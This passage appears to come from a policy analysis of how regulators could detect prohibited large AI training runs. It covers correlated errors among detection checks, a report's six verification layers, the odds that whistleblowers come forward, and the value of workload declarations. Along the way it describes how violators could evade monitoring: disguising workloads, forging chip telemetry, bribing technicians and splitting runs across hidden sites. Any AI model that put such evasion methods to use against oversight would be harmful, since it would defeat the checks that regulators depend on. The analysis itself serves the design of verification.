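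The disguise would also make the four groups above misleading. If the checks' errors were independent, about five of the ten prohibited runs would set off exactly one check, and the chance that a workload setting off only one check is prohibited would rise from 0.6 to 6 per cent. A regulator that cleared those workloads based on tests without disguises would clear about half the prohibited runs.

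False alarms can coincide too. A job that processes documents in regular batches might look like training in both the chip counters and the power readings. If the errors are independent, the meter also flags only 1 per cent of the classifier's 61 false alarms, or about 0.6 lawful customers. If it flagged 10 per cent, about six lawful customers would trigger both alarms. In the worst case, all 20 of the meter's false alarms would be among the classifier's 61, and requiring both alarms would produce as many false alarms as using the meter alone.

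The regulator therefore needs to know how often the meter flags lawful workloads that the classifier has already flagged. None of these studies measured that. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug for 49 workloads, but they used the plug to check the chip's own power readings, not as a separate detector.

Checks that share a source of data can also fail together. If an operator forges the chip counter readings, a second classifier that reads the same counters adds nothing, even if its design is very different. The two detectors in Kimpson's experiment shared a probe and the recordings that set their cut-offs. If training took place during those recordings, it could blind the declaration check and would probably raise the classifier's cut-off as well.

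A dishonest operator is the most serious shared cause of failure. The operator of a data centre writes the declaration, keeps the log of chip-hours and controls the software that reports telemetry. If all three agree, the operator may have falsified them to match. A sealed meter, customers' own bills or the chipmaker's sales records would be more useful than a fourth record from the operator.

Even an uncommon shared failure can matter more than all other errors. If the two checks' errors were independent, about one run in 2,300 would escape both. But if one developer in ten could bribe a technician who maintains both instruments, at least one run in ten would escape, more than 200 times as many. Adding a third instrument maintained by the same technician would not help.

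### Which of the six layers fail together

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* analyses this problem in the most detail, drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Each of its six layers is a full set of methods that could verify compliance by itself, which no classifier can do. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The report calls them all "largely independent" but also identifies several problems that would weaken more than one layer.

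| Problem | What it weakens | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Training spread over thousands of consumer devices | All three technical layers, because they focus on AI chips | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, because so many people would be involved |
| AI doing most of the research and engineering | The layers that rely on people, because fewer would know | The technical layers |
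| A small, closely watched team | Mainly whistleblowers and interviews | The technical layers |
| Insecure or sabotaged hardware | Mainly the chips' own security features, but also the other devices | The layers that rely on people |

The table suggests that a regulator with a power meter gains more from a whistleblower programme than from a second kind of power meter. The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about the run. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. Colleagues who face the same threats do not decide independently, so 94 per cent is probably too high.

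Layers can also strengthen one another. An operator who wants to defeat a chip's security features needs people who know how, and one academic interviewed for the report estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Tampering with a technical layer could therefore expose the operator to whistleblowers who knew nothing about the training run.

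Hardware flaws are harder to contain because some cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to the report. A flaw in a common chip could undermine signed telemetry, remote attestation and every other check that depends on the chip's security, possibly for years. Separate monitoring devices would also need protection, but a regulator could buy them from suppliers it trusts and replace them without replacing the AI chips.

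Several layers are of little use if they all watch the same place. The report divides verification into four tasks:

- confirming that operators have described their declared work accurately;
- confirming that this work obeys the rules;
- confirming that known data centres do no large undeclared work;
- confirming that there are no large hidden clusters of chips.

A violator will exploit whichever task the regulator does worst. If the regulator would detect 95 per cent of prohibited runs at known sites but only 40 per cent at hidden ones, its real detection rate is about 40 per cent, and adding meters at known sites will not raise it. A violator could also split a run between a known site and a hidden one. The report suggests leaving a margin for this, for instance by looking in each task for violations half as large as the overall limit, or 5 × 10^25 operations under a ban at 10^26.

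The report treats workload classification as a supplement because distinguishing training from inference is too crude for most of the rules it considers, such as one on which safety tests a model must pass. However, it notes that classification could be more useful when a rule covers only model development, because providers could establish how much computing went into development and inspectors could limit their closer checks to that part. A ban on large training runs is such a rule, so classifiers are more useful here than the report's general assessment suggests.

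### Why even a false declaration helps

The earlier arithmetic left out lawful training. Suppose that 400 of the 1,990 lawful workloads are training runs below the legal limit. The classifier would recognise about 396 of them as training, but these would be false alarms because the ban does not cover them. Other lawful work would produce 49 more false alarms. With the 9 alarms for prohibited runs, the regulator would have 454 in total, of which only 2 per cent would concern prohibited runs.

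Declarations solve most of this problem. If the 400 honest customers declare that they are training, the provider only has to check the size of their runs. If the ten violators declare something else, the classifier raises 59 alarms among the remaining 1,600 workloads, of which 17 per cent are correct. The same classifier therefore raises 87 per cent fewer alarms than it did without declarations.

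Violators can lie, but the lie has to be specific. They might claim to be running a chatbot, which should have users, or a lawful training run, whose number of operations an investigator can check. If the law requires operators to declare all their work, a developer that declares nothing has already broken it.

A specific claim also makes a violation easier to punish. Proving that Larkspur carried out a prohibited run could take weeks, because the regulator would have to show that Larkspur used more than 10^26 operations to train one model. The regulator might be able to prove the declaration false just by showing that the chatbot had no users. If deliberately false declarations were an offence punished by loss of access to chips, the regulator could stop Larkspur without first measuring the run.

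Declarations also help divide blame between customer and provider. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if a provider had a duty to report violations it could reasonably have detected, failing to report them could indicate complicity. A regulator could compare the declaration and telemetry on file to check whether Larkspur had deceived the provider or the provider had ignored an obvious contradiction.

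Honest customers will sometimes forget to update their declarations. If 5 per cent of the 400 lawful trainers did so, they would cause about 20 more alarms, and a question from the provider should settle most of them. The law should not punish a customer that corrects its declaration before anyone asks, because punishment would give customers a reason to hide their mistakes.
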